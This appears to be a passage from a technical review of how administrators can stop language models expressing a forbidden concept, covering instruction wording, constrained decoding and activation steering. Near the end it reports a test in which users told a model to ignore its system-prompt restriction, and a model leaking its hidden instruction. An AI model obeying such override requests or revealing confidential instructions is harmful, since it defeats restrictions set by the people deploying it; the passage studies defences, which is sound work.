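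Three of the models were able to keep 59% to 96% of the original length when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit the ban, compared with 13% to 52% when they did everything in one step. An administrator could use the same two steps to restrict a concept, as long as the user never sees the first draft.

These losses are probably larger than an ordinary ban would cause, since almost any English text needs "the" but most texts don't need "wine". Still, an instruction not to open with a phrase like "Certainly!" made the most fragile model's answers 40% less comprehensive, even though it restricted only the first few words.

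Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found that the measured drop in quality depended on how the answers were scored. The drop was only 3.5% when a judge rated answers one at a time, but 23% when a judge compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. Li and colleagues had their answers rated one at a time, so their method may have reduced quality more than the table shows.

### Does the wording matter?

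Models can follow the same requirement at quite different rates depending on its wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length. In their main comparison of eleven models, "Answer using exactly eight words" worked 49.5% of the time, "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" 39.0%, and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" 28.9%.

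The other results don't support the conclusion that negative instructions are bad. "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the positive version. A positive sentence that just put the number at the end did almost as badly as the "avoid" version. When the task was to produce JSON, a strict data format, "avoid" did best, though no version succeeded more than 21% of the time.

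Zhan and colleagues asked models to use a given keyword exactly once, rather than forbidding it. Across six models, success fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". The usual mistake with "avoid" was to leave the keyword out. This is the opposite of priming. The models seemed to drop the word just because "avoid" was next to it, even though the full sentence required it. The effect varied a lot, and the two Claude models in this test hardly showed it.

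Rana suggests not naming the forbidden word. An administrator could instead name its category ("Do not mention any cities") or say what the answer should contain. Rana didn't test either idea and expects them to help only where mentioning the word raises its probability, so they wouldn't prevent most failures. Naming the category also helps less when the administrator wants to ban a whole category. "Do not mention wine" already names a category, and replacing "wine" with "alcohol" would ban beer as well. The model also has to work out what belongs to the category, which GPT-3 failed to do when it named a Prime Minister despite a ban on politicians.

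AI companies recommend positive instructions too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, advises users to replace "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. OpenAI gives similar advice, with a customer-service chatbot as the example. Its improved prompt includes an instruction to refer customers to a help article, but still lists "username or password" as things not to ask for. Anthropic's sample prompts also contain "DO NOT" and "NEVER". Neither company gives figures, so their advice isn't evidence that a ban backfires.

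A positive instruction is easy to write for a single scene. For example, "The guests drink pomegranate juice" specifies what is in the goblets without mentioning wine. Writing one is harder for a chatbot that has to handle any request, because the administrator can't name a substitute for every situation. Telling the model to stick to a permitted topic is more general, but it also excludes much besides the unwanted concept.

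Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule, and notes that Claude can generalise from it. In its example, the user explains that a speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Giving a reason could also help when restricting a concept. "These stories are for children under ten, so leave out alcohol" gives the model a basis for excluding merlot, a hangover or a filled goblet, even though the instruction doesn't name them.

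### Do newer models comply more often?

Current models are much better at avoiding a single word. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on up to twelve simultaneous rules about a short text. On average, the models obeyed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 87.4% of the time with eight or more rules. Compliance with most other rules fell far more as rules were added. For example, the models wrote the exact number of sentences required 100% of the time when that was the only rule, but 54% of the time across all tests.

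Stronger models also cope better with long lists of rules. In *LIFT* (2026), each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in a document lowered compliance by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Reasoning before answering can also help. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), turning off reasoning lowered gpt-oss-20b's success rate to 72.2% in a version of the party game Taboo.

A ban may still weaken over a long conversation. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a set of formatting rules near the start of a software-debugging session that also contained long tool descriptions. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, although it always included a required reference number. But compliance with a ban on the word "however" was still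 at least 90% at turn 25, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all its rules throughout. Repeating the rules during the conversation restored compliance.

Semantic pressure may explain the difference between bullet points and "however". Models tend to use bullet points in the kind of incident report that Gamage requested, while "however" is easy to replace. Similarly, in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99% of the rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it.

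Current models therefore probably have different failure rates from the small ones, but the link between pressure and failure probably still holds. Vasileva's 98% can't be compared directly with the 56% success rate in Rana's hardest group, because Vasileva chose the forbidden word and the topic separately, so many of the texts may never have needed the word, while Rana banned the most natural answer. Running Rana's prompts on a 2026 model would show whether the failure rates and the link still apply, and Rana lists tests on other models as future work.

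It is less clear whether better models lose less quality. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more quality than the small one, but Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models of 2026.

For concepts, even the 98% is optimistic, because it comes from a check for words. An administrator can better estimate how well an instruction will work by running typical requests without the ban and counting how many answers express the concept. If 2 answers out of 100 mention wine, an instruction may be enough, but if 90 do, the administrator should expect some answers to mention it despite the instruction, and check them before users see them.

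## How do methods for controllable text generation block a concept?

Controllable text generation covers methods that give a model's output a chosen property, such as a polite tone, an easy reading level or a particular topic. In concept restriction, that property is the absence of a concept. An instruction in the prompt is one such method, but it only changes the model's input. The methods below change the probabilities the program uses to draw each token, so they can block a word even when the model would have ignored an instruction. Blocking a concept is harder than blocking a word because the program has to estimate what an unfinished text will express.

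### What a ban should do to the probabilities

Let p(x | u) be the probability that the model answers request u with output x when there is no ban. An administrator who forbids concept c wants the model to write as it normally would, minus the outputs that express c. In probability theory this means conditioning on "not c", and Bayes' rule gives

p(x | u, not c) = p(x | u) × p(not c | x, u) ÷ p(not c | u)

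The last term is the same for every output and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without it, the rule becomes

p(x | u, not c) ∝ p(x | u) × p(not c | x, u)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the ordinary model, and the second is the probability that x is free of the forbidden concept.

Suppose a user asks what to drink with dinner, and the model answers "a glass of wine" with probability 0.5, "a cup of tea" with 0.3 and "a glass of water" with 0.2. If the checker gives only yes-or-no judgments, the second factor is 0 for wine and 1 for the others. Wine drops to 0, while tea and water rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Tea is still 1.5 times as likely as water, so the ban hasn't changed the relative probabilities of the permitted answers.

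*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) calls this recipe simple but impractical, because the program would have to list every possible output. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of just 20 tokens.

A program can reach the same result without a list by generating an answer, checking it, and starting again if it breaks the ban. The number of attempts depends on how often the model's answers comply by chance. The program needs ten attempts on average if one answer in ten avoids wine, and a thousand if one in a thousand does.

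### A shortcut that distorts permitted text

A common alternative is to divide by the probability that the output does express the concept, raised to some power γ:

new score of x = p(x | u) ÷ p(c | x)^γ

This is convenient because division of probabilities becomes subtraction of logits, so the program can subtract a multiple of some "wine score" from each token's logit. Negative prompts for image generators follow much the same formula. But pushing away from a concept is different from conditioning on its absence, as two pairs of equally likely outputs show:

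| The pair | p(c given x) | Exact conditioning | Shortcut with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both almost certainly comply | 0.01 and 0.001 | 49.8% and 50.2% | 9% and 91% |
| One is doubtful, one almost certainly violates | 0.5 and 0.99 | 98% and 2% | 66% and 34% |

In the first pair, exact conditioning multiplies the outputs' probabilities by 0.99 and 0.999, which barely changes the balance between them. The shortcut multiplies them by 100 and 1,000. If the first output is about a fruit bowl and the second about a railway, the shortcut strongly favours the railway, although neither mentions wine.

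In the second pair, the shortcut is too weak and leaves a third of the probability on a text that is almost certainly about wine. Raising γ to 10 would cut that to about 0.1%, but would also make the railway text ten billion times as likely as the fruit bowl text, so no single value of γ works well for both pairs.

### Masking tokens and going back

Models write one token at a time, so the exact rule also needs a version for single tokens:

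p(next token | text so far, not c) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(finished text avoids c | text so far, next token)

The second factor depends on everything the model might still write. If the ban covers only a string, the program can replace this factor with a token mask, which is 0 if the token would break the ban and 1 otherwise. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes the standard procedure. At each step, the program works out which tokens the rule allows, sets the logits of the others to minus infinity, draws one of the allowed tokens, and updates its record of how far the text has got. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a masked token can never appear.

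Words made of several tokens are harder to block. *Don't Say It!*, the study of the game Taboo, tried two solutions. The first prepares a fixed mask before the model starts writing. The mask blocks every token that forms the beginning of a forbidden word's stem or that begins with the stem. For "wine", it would block "winery", "win" and "w", because the model could spell the forbidden word from such pieces.

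In the second solution, the program waits until the model has finished a word and then compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If it matches one, the program goes back to the word's first token, masks that token at that position, and lets the model continue. The model can now write "win", but the program discards the tokens already generated for each forbidden word.

*Antislop* (2025) extends backtracking to whole phrases that language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". When one appears, the program returns to where it began and reduces the probability of its first token:

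new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The administrator chooses s between 0 and 1. An s of 0.1 makes the token ten times less likely, and an s of 1 makes it ten billion times less likely. If the program draws the same token again, it keeps the phrase. This is sensible for restrictions on style, where the phrase may occasionally be the right one, but not for protecting a trade secret.

All these methods compare strings, so they let paraphrases through, just as a word list does. That works for the game Taboo, where a player has to convey a concept without using its most obvious words, but not for an administrator who wants to block the concept itself.

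### Choosing among whole sentences

Masks can also distort the probabilities of permitted text, even when the ban is on strings. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck imagine a model that writes eight sentences with equal probability, in which Adam or Poorva loves or hates dogs or cats. A rule then requires any sentence about Adam to be "Adam loves cats". Five sentences remain, so each should have a probability of 20%. But the mask allows both names as the first word, because either can still lead to a permitted sentence. The model therefore begins with Adam half the time and must then write "loves cats", so "Adam loves cats" appears in 50% of outputs instead of 20%.

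A mask that blocks the word "wine" has no effect until the model has written "She raised a glass of". By then, the model can't write that she raised a hand instead, which might have been the more natural way to avoid wine.

Their method, Gen-C, corrects whole sentences:

1. The model writes a sentence x without any restriction.
2. For each position in x, the program computes how likely every possible token would be there if the other tokens stayed the same. Treating the positions as independent gives a simple distribution, qₓ, over sentences similar to x.
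3. Because the positions are independent, the program can condition this simple distribution on the rule exactly. It then draws a sentence y that obeys the rule.
4. The program does this for several sentences, gives each y a weight, and draws the final output according to the weights.

The weight corrects for the difference between the simple distribution and the real model:

w = [p(y) × q_y(x)] ÷ [p(x) × qₓ(y | rule)]

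A repaired sentence gets a high weight if the model was likely to write it, and a low weight if the procedure produces it too often. Gen-C also covers the different ways of splitting a banned word into tokens. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck prove that every output satisfies the rule. The outputs match the model's true conditional distribution only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

In one illustration, an insult that begins "He's full of" becomes "He's full time employed". The new sentence complies with the ban but has an unrelated meaning, so the guarantee doesn't cover the second condition for a good output, which is that it still serves the permitted part of the request.

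The test of Gen-C used Llama 3 8B and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of almost 100,000 text openings that range from harmless to very toxic. The rule banned a list of swear words and slurs. A separate toxicity detector, Perspective API, then scored the continuations. The table shows how often at least one of several continuations of the same opening was toxic.

| Method | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings |
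|---|---|---|
| No ban | 38.30% | 7.60% |
| Word mask | 32.43% | 6.93% |
| Gen-C | 28.00% | 6.35% |

Masking and Gen-C banned the same words, but Gen-C reduced toxicity about 1.7 times as much after toxic openings, with the same fluency. This is likely because masking often can't fix a sentence whose meaning is already toxic, while Gen-C can replace the sentence. However, the proof covers only the listed words, and the model still produced toxic text without them after 28% of the toxic openings.

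### Cognac and the model's own knowledge

String methods can come closer to blocking concepts if they use a better list of strings. Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2022, when they built a benchmark, Cognac, and an accompanying method, CognacGen. Cognac was the first benchmark they knew of to combine a topic and a forbidden concept in plain-language instructions.

Cognac's test items come from WordNet and Wikidata. The WordNet part covers five broad categories (animals, vehicles, art, food and sport) and has 3,073 pairs, each made up of a topic and a narrower forbidden concept from the same branch, such as bivalves without scallops. The Wikidata part has 540 pairs about people's occupation, citizenship, education, and places of birth and death. Each test item also contains three example sentences about the topic, some of which may express the forbidden concept. The researchers picked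 the forbidden concept based on what the language model GPT-2 XL was likely to write next, which makes the items harder than if they had picked it at random.

The string-matching checker counts an output as a success if it contains a name that belongs to the topic and no name listed under the forbidden concept.

CognacGen follows the exact rule in outline. If E stands for the example sentences, t for being on topic and c here for obeying the constraint, the target is

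p(x | E, t, c) ∝ p(x | E) × p(t | x) × p(c | x)

The ordinary model supplies the first factor. A copy of the same model estimates the other two by answering questions about the topic and the forbidden concept. Chen and colleagues compare three kinds of guidance, with "wine" as their example:

- The binary verifier lets the model write ahead until it has a complete name, then asks, "Is pinot noir a type of wine?" If "yes" is more likely than "no", the program marks the tokens "pinot" and "noir".
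- Top-k guidance asks, "What are some examples of wine?" and marks the 40 tokens most likely to begin the answer, such as "merlot" and "malbec".
- Textual examples come from the same question, but the model writes out a longer answer, such as "merlot, cabernet, pinot noir, pinot gris".

The third kind stores the names in a prefix tree, which records the tokens that can follow each token. The first level contains "merlot", "cabernet" and "pinot", and the branch from "pinot" leads to "noir" and "gris". The program marks "noir" only when the previous token is "pinot", so it doesn't interfere with "film noir".

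At each step the program then adjusts the logits o:

new probabilities = softmax(o + α × o_t − β × o_c)

Here o_t has a 1 for every token marked for the topic and a 0 for every other token, and o_c does the same for the forbidden concept. The numbers α and β set the strength.

Suppose the next token is "merlot" with probability 0.6, "water" with 0.3 and "juice" with 0.1. The program has marked "merlot" as forbidden, and β is 3. Subtracting 3 from a logit multiplies the token's unscaled probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05, so "merlot" falls from 0.6 to 0.03. The three numbers now add up to 0.43, and dividing each by that sum gives about 0.07 for "merlot", 0.70 for "water" and 0.23 for "juice".

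Water is still three times as likely as juice, as exact conditioning requires if both are equally safe. Setting β to 3 means assuming that a text containing "merlot" has a 5% chance of obeying the ban. Chen and colleagues set β to 100, which is practically a mask, and α to 5, which raises a topic token's probability relative to other tokens about 150-fold. Such a large β also blocks the first token of every listed name, even in texts where that token means something else.

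### How well CognacGen worked

When the program received the topic and the forbidden concept directly, textual examples succeeded most often, in 36.2% of the WordNet items and 35.8% of the Wikidata items. Top-k guidance did about as well on WordNet (36.0%) but reached only 25.4% on Wikidata, where most names have several tokens. The binary verifier reached 28.0% on WordNet and 22.8% on Wikidata.

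In a more realistic test, the system had to find the topic and the ban in an instruction with unfamiliar wording. For this, the researchers trained a small set of extra numbers that the program places before the model's input, and left the model unchanged. They compared CognacGen, which runs on GPT-2 XL, with GPT-2 XL alone and with two models more than a hundred times as large. One of these, InstructGPT, had also been trained to follow instructions.

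| Benchmark and model | On topic | Violations | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet: GPT-2 XL | 86.8% | 74.8% | 12.0% |
| WordNet: CognacGen | 54.8% | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| WordNet: GPT-3 | 57.0% | 34.8% | 22.4% |
| WordNet: InstructGPT | 82.6% | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Wikidata: GPT-2 XL | 38.6% | 37.0% | 18.4% |
| Wikidata: CognacGen | 43.9% | 19.7% | 31.8% |
| Wikidata: GPT-3 | 25.2% | 11.1% | 20.2% |
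| Wikidata: InstructGPT | 52.5% | 16.7% | 41.9% |

CognacGen cut violations on WordNet by more than two thirds, but its outputs also strayed from the topic much more often. In WordNet, every forbidden name also belongs to the topic, so it makes sense to compare only the outputs that stayed on topic. Among these, 86% of GPT-2 XL's outputs violated the ban, compared with 41% for both CognacGen and InstructGPT. Guidance therefore made a small model as good at avoiding the concept as a large one trained to follow instructions, but InstructGPT stayed on topic far more often.

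The outputs could be odd, too. Asked for British citizens who weren't politicians, CognacGen named George Orwell, but described him as an "essayist laureate".

Chen and colleagues also replaced the model's own list of names with the complete list from Wikidata. Success rose from 35.8% to 73.0%, and violations fell from 14.2% to 0.4%. This suggests that gaps in the model's list caused many of the failures. But the program now avoided the same names that the checker searched for, so the 0.4% doesn't include violations that don't involve a listed name. For example, a phrase like "the man who led Britain through the Blitz" would pass both the guidance and the checker.

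Removing the prefix tree cut success from 35.8% to 10.4%. Violations also fell, to 3.2%, but only 11.2% of outputs stayed on topic. In this test, the tree mainly helped the model write the permitted names correctly.

### Estimating where a sentence is going

A text can become likely to involve a forbidden concept before it contains any forbidden name. For example, most continuations of "The sommelier drew the cork and poured" involve wine. A program that estimates this likelihood early can steer the sentence elsewhere, perhaps before the sommelier appears. This estimate is the second factor in the exact rule for single tokens, and methods differ mainly in how they compute it.

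One option is to ask a language model. Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, describe the constraint in words and measure how likely the model would be to write that description after the unfinished text:

R = log p(description | text so far) ÷ number of tokens in the description

The program then picks the continuations with the highest value of log p(text so far | request) + λ × R, where λ sets the weight of R. This method requires no training, and the description can cover any concept. For toxicity, Tu and colleagues used the description "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment."

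On 1,000 prompts, this reduced the probability of a toxic continuation from 21.5% to 12.5% for Falcon-7B-Instruct and from 14.0% to 10.8% for Alpaca-7B. The gains are modest, probably because the models were bad at evaluating unfinished text. When Tu and colleagues had models rank pairs of texts by toxicity, most exceeded the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, but few exceeded about 60%. In a similar test with required keywords, models ranked complete sentences well but did much worse on fragments that differed only in their last word.

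Another option is to train an extra model for each property, as GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts (all 2021) do. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) avoids most of this training. Its method first trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model produces text by moving between a fixed number of internal states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Its text is far worse than a language model's, but the probabilities of everything that follows depend only on the current state. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of the text and add up the probabilities of all possible continuations exactly, without listing them.

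This only works if the checker is simple as well. Weng and colleagues use one that gives each token a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

p(text complies) = w(token 1) × w(token 2) × … × w(token n)

If "wine" has a weight of 0.05 and the other tokens have a weight of 1, any text that contains "wine" once scores 0.05. The checker gives "a glass of wine" and "a wine-coloured coat" the same score, because the score doesn't depend on how words combine. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity doesn't fully fit this form.

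Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, still beat approaches with more elaborate checkers. When GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations, at least one was toxic 25.4% of the time. TRACE reduced this to 2.6%, whereas GeDi reduced it only to 21.7% and DExperts to 12.8%. TRACE made generation about 10% slower, while the other two took two to three times as long as the model alone. Training for a new property took about ten seconds. An administrator could combine several bans by multiplying their scores, as Weng and colleagues did when they asked for text that was both political and non-toxic.

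Hidden Markov models take little account of the preceding text. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, give the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed what their standard hidden Markov model predicted next, though "season" fits only the sentence about the coach. Their method, LTLA, uses the language model's activations to choose the hidden Markov model's starting state, so that the predictions depend more on the context. LTLA lowered average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015 and added 14% to generation time.

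Ahmed, Belem and colleagues keep a neural network as the checker, so it can respond to how words combine. For each of the most likely next tokens, their method SConE drafts a rough continuation with a smaller model. The checker scores the draft, and the program computes the gradient, which indicates how the score would change if the words changed slightly. It then estimates the average score of all similar continuations:

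estimate = score of draft + gradient · (average embedding − embedding of draft)

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text means. The average here is over sentences close to the draft. The program multiplies each token's probability by the estimate for that token and rescales the results.

On 400 prompts, SConE reduced Llama 3.2 1B's probability of producing a toxic continuation from 37.25% to 0.25%. Best-of-N, which generates several complete answers and keeps the one the checker scores highest, reduced it to 2.75%. The difference was larger when the desired outputs were rare. When the goal was instead to produce toxic continuations of harmless prompts, best-of-N succeeded for 37% of them and SConE for 88%. Similarly, if a request almost always leads to wine, best-of-N may have no wine-free answer to choose from.

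But the toxicity classifier that steered SConE also scored its outputs. If the classifier misses a certain kind of sarcasm, the steering doesn't remove that sarcasm, and the evaluation counts the output as a success.

### Guarantees about strings and estimates of meaning

In a test where outputs had to contain certain keywords, LTLA met the requirement 100% of the time. It also greatly reduced toxicity, but without guaranteeing that outputs would be non-toxic. A program can track exactly which strings a text contains and which it could still contain, but it needs a trained classifier to recognise toxicity. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) likewise notes that GeDi and FUDGE do not guarantee that an output satisfies the constraint exactly.

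Even perfect conditioning on a checker's output lets through the violations that the checker misses. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers express wine, and a checker flags 90% of them and no harmless answers. A program that discards every flagged answer removes 36 and keeps 64, of which 4 still express wine, a violation rate of about 6%. To lower this rate further, the administrator needs a better checker.

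### Decoding methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has reduced how much computation these methods need and how much they distort the output. Much of it uses sequential Monte Carlo, in which the program writes several texts at once, regularly scores them, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Because this method compares whole texts as they develop, it can correct the kind of distortion that masks cause. Its main weakness is that it may need many texts, and after a few rounds nearly all of them can be copies of the same one.

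*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) speeds up the checking of tokens against a rule. The program draws a token, tests it, and draws again if it breaks the rule, which takes orders of magnitude fewer checks than testing every token in the vocabulary. The number of checks falls further as the model gives more probability to tokens that follow the rule. The program also computes weights that correct the result for the whole text. The experiments include database queries, the data format JSON and text patterns, all of which have exact rules.

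*Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo with a reward for good outputs, without further training. It also surveys earlier methods that control toxicity and the sentiment of reviews, but these required training additional networks to evaluate unfinished text.

Simple word statistics can also work well for style. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) count which tokens are typical of, say, elementary reading material and add a fixed bonus to their logits whenever the model already gives them a high probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text had the intended reading level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for a prompt alone. The prompt was a weak baseline because they used a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions. An and colleagues also limit their aim to how a model writes and exclude what it writes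 about, which a concept restriction has to control.

Decoding methods are therefore reliable for banned words and formats and promising for toxicity, but there is less evidence that they can block a particular concept. The toxicity results above come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and toxicity checkers can be trained on large collections of labelled examples. An administrator who wants to ban mentions of scallops or a secret merger would have to create such examples or rely on a language model's judgement, as Chen and colleagues did.

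These methods also need the model's logits at every step. An administrator who runs an open model has them, but a company that rents a closed model can usually adjust only a fixed list of token scores. The company's closest substitute is to have the model write several complete answers and discard those that fail a check.

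## Can a concept be suppressed or removed inside a language model?

Masks and logit adjustments act at the end of a model's computation. An administrator who runs an open model can also intervene earlier. Steering changes the activations while the model generates text, and the administrator can switch it off for any request. Unlearning changes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so it affects every request. Either could in principle suppress "merlot", "una copa de vino" and the description of a filled goblet with a single intervention, if the model represents them similarly.

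### Concepts as directions

An activation typically contains thousands of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most research on steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The further an activation lies in the direction for wine, the more strongly the model represents wine at that position in the text.

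If h is the activation and w is a direction of length 1, the dot product measures how much of the concept the activation contains:

amount = h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

new h = h + α × w

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. In an invented model with only two numbers per activation, suppose the wine direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the activation after "She raised a glass of" is (5, 5). The amount of wine is 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 7. Setting α to −7 adds −7 times the wine direction, which changes the activation to (5 − 5.6, 5 − 4.2) = (−0.6, 0.8) and reduces the amount of wine to 0.

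The trouble with a fixed α is that it also changes text that has nothing to do with wine. A gated version removes only as much of the concept as it finds:

new h = h − max(0, h · w) × w

The function max(0, …), called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0. The table compares the two versions on the sentence about the glass and on a text about railways.

| Text | Activation | Amount of wine | After steering with α = −7 | After gated removal |
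|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She raised a glass of" | (5, 5) | 7 | (−0.6, 0.8), amount 0 | (−0.6, 0.8), amount 0 |
| A text about railways | (−3, 4) | 0 | (−8.6, −0.2), amount −7 | (−3, 4), amount 0 |

Gated removal does not change the railway text, while the fixed subtraction moves it to a point that may not correspond to any normal text. But gated removal can still damage related concepts. If the direction for grapes is (0, 1), the sentence about the glass has 5 units of grapes before removal and 0.8 after, because the grapes direction overlaps with the removed one.

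### Finding the direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on texts with and without wine, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. If the averages are (4.8, 4.1) and (0.8, 1.1), the difference is (4, 3), and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). This takes little computation, but the direction includes anything else that distinguishes the two groups. If all the wine texts are restaurant reviews, subtracting the direction will also suppress restaurants.

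A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. It is called "sparse" because most features are inactive at any one time. It doesn't need examples of a chosen concept to learn these features. People or models name each feature afterwards, for example "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts that activate it.

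The administrator still has to pick the right feature, and the dictionary may not contain one for the concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also cites findings that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features, and that random autoencoders matched trained ones on some tests.

Both kinds of direction did much worse than an instruction in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways to bring a concept into answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. On a scale from 0 to 2, an instruction scored 1.08, a difference between averages scored 0.32 and a sparse-autoencoder feature scored 0.19. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that better selection of features later raised the sparse-autoencoder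 score to 0.55.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports that some concepts that seemed impossible to steer became completely steerable after subtle changes in how their directions were extracted. A failed attempt to steer a concept therefore doesn't show that the model has no usable direction for it.

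### Training a direction for suppression

Engineers can also train the direction, adjusting its numbers until steering has the desired effect. Wu and colleagues' method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), jointly trains the direction for adding and suppressing a concept. For each concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", the training data contains 72 requests, each with an ordinary answer and an answer that includes the concept.

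When the program adds the direction, training makes y_c more likely than y. When it removes the direction with the gated formula, training makes y more likely than y_c. For removal, the quantity to increase is

Δ = (b ÷ length of y) × log p(y) − (1 ÷ length of y_c) × log p(y_c)

Both probabilities come from the model with the direction removed. Dividing by length stops training from favouring an answer just because it is short. The weight b is at least 1 and grows when the unmodified model gives a higher probability to the answer with the concept. The loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as Δ rises, plus the matching term for adding the concept.

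For the main suppression test, a language model rewrote ordinary requests to draw out the forbidden concept. A judge model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three measures: how strongly it expressed the concept, how well it followed the request, and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues subtracted the concept score from 2, so that avoiding the concept earned points, and took the harmonic mean of the three numbers. Fluent text that ignores the request therefore gets 0, while an answer that avoids the concept completely (2), half follows the request (1) and is fluent (2) gets 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5.

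One test compared RePS with a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. In a separate test, the user's message told the model to ignore that prompt. The table gives the combined scores.

| Model and steered layer | Ordinary test: instruction | Ordinary test: RePS | User overrides: instruction | User overrides: RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
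| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The instruction worked better than steering in every ordinary test. But when users tried to override it, its score fell steadily as the models got larger, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the user's instruction to ignore the earlier one. Steering held up better because a user can't remove it by asking, but it had to be applied at the right layer. At layer 31 of the 9B model, steering with RePS did slightly worse than the instruction even when users tried to override it.

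The override test used 20 rule-based restrictions that a program can check, similar to a ban on telephone numbers, so it is weaker evidence about concepts such as wine. Wu and colleagues also suppressed concepts with a fixed negative α, although they had trained the direction with gated removal. A fixed α may disturb harmless text more than gated removal does, as in the railway example. The combined score doesn't show whether RePS lost points because the model expressed the concept or because it wrote worse answers.

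Another test filled the prompt with many example exchanges that broke the restriction. On Gemma 3 12B, steering did much better than an instruction placed before the user's message and about as well as one placed after it. But the model tended to reveal the contents of the instruction placed after the message, which is a problem for an administrator who wants to hide a merger.

### What steering costs

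Most steering vectors act on every token, including those the model generates. Bao and colleagues instead add the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt, usually the first two and the last two. The model stores the results of its computation for these tokens and attends to them as it writes, so the vector still influences the answer. They also train the vector's strength, α, together with its direction. Otherwise, an engineer has to sample hundreds of answers per vector to find a strength that works without spoiling the text.

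They tested general ability with short versions of two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions on many subjects and one of arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Both kinds of vector in the table come from preference training similar to RePS.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: questions | Gemma 2 9B: arithmetic | Qwen2.5 32B: questions | Qwen2.5 32B: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
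| No steering | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Instruction | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Vector on all tokens | 41.3 | 4.2 | 39.2 | 6.9 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 56.2 | 66.8 | 59.2 | 79.2 |

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, and applying the vector only to the prompt avoided most of this damage. But these vectors added a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to every answer. Suppression probably does less damage, because arithmetic answers seldom mention wine and gated removal should therefore change them little. An administrator would still have to measure the damage for each concept.

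Prompt-only steering might also wear off before the end of a long text. That would be a serious problem for suppression, because wine might not come up until the fifth paragraph of a story. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the prompt-only vector scored 0.58 for steering on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.75 for the vector applied to all tokens. On the larger Qwen model, the prompt-only vector scored higher, at 1.08 compared with 0.90.

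### A model with named concepts built in

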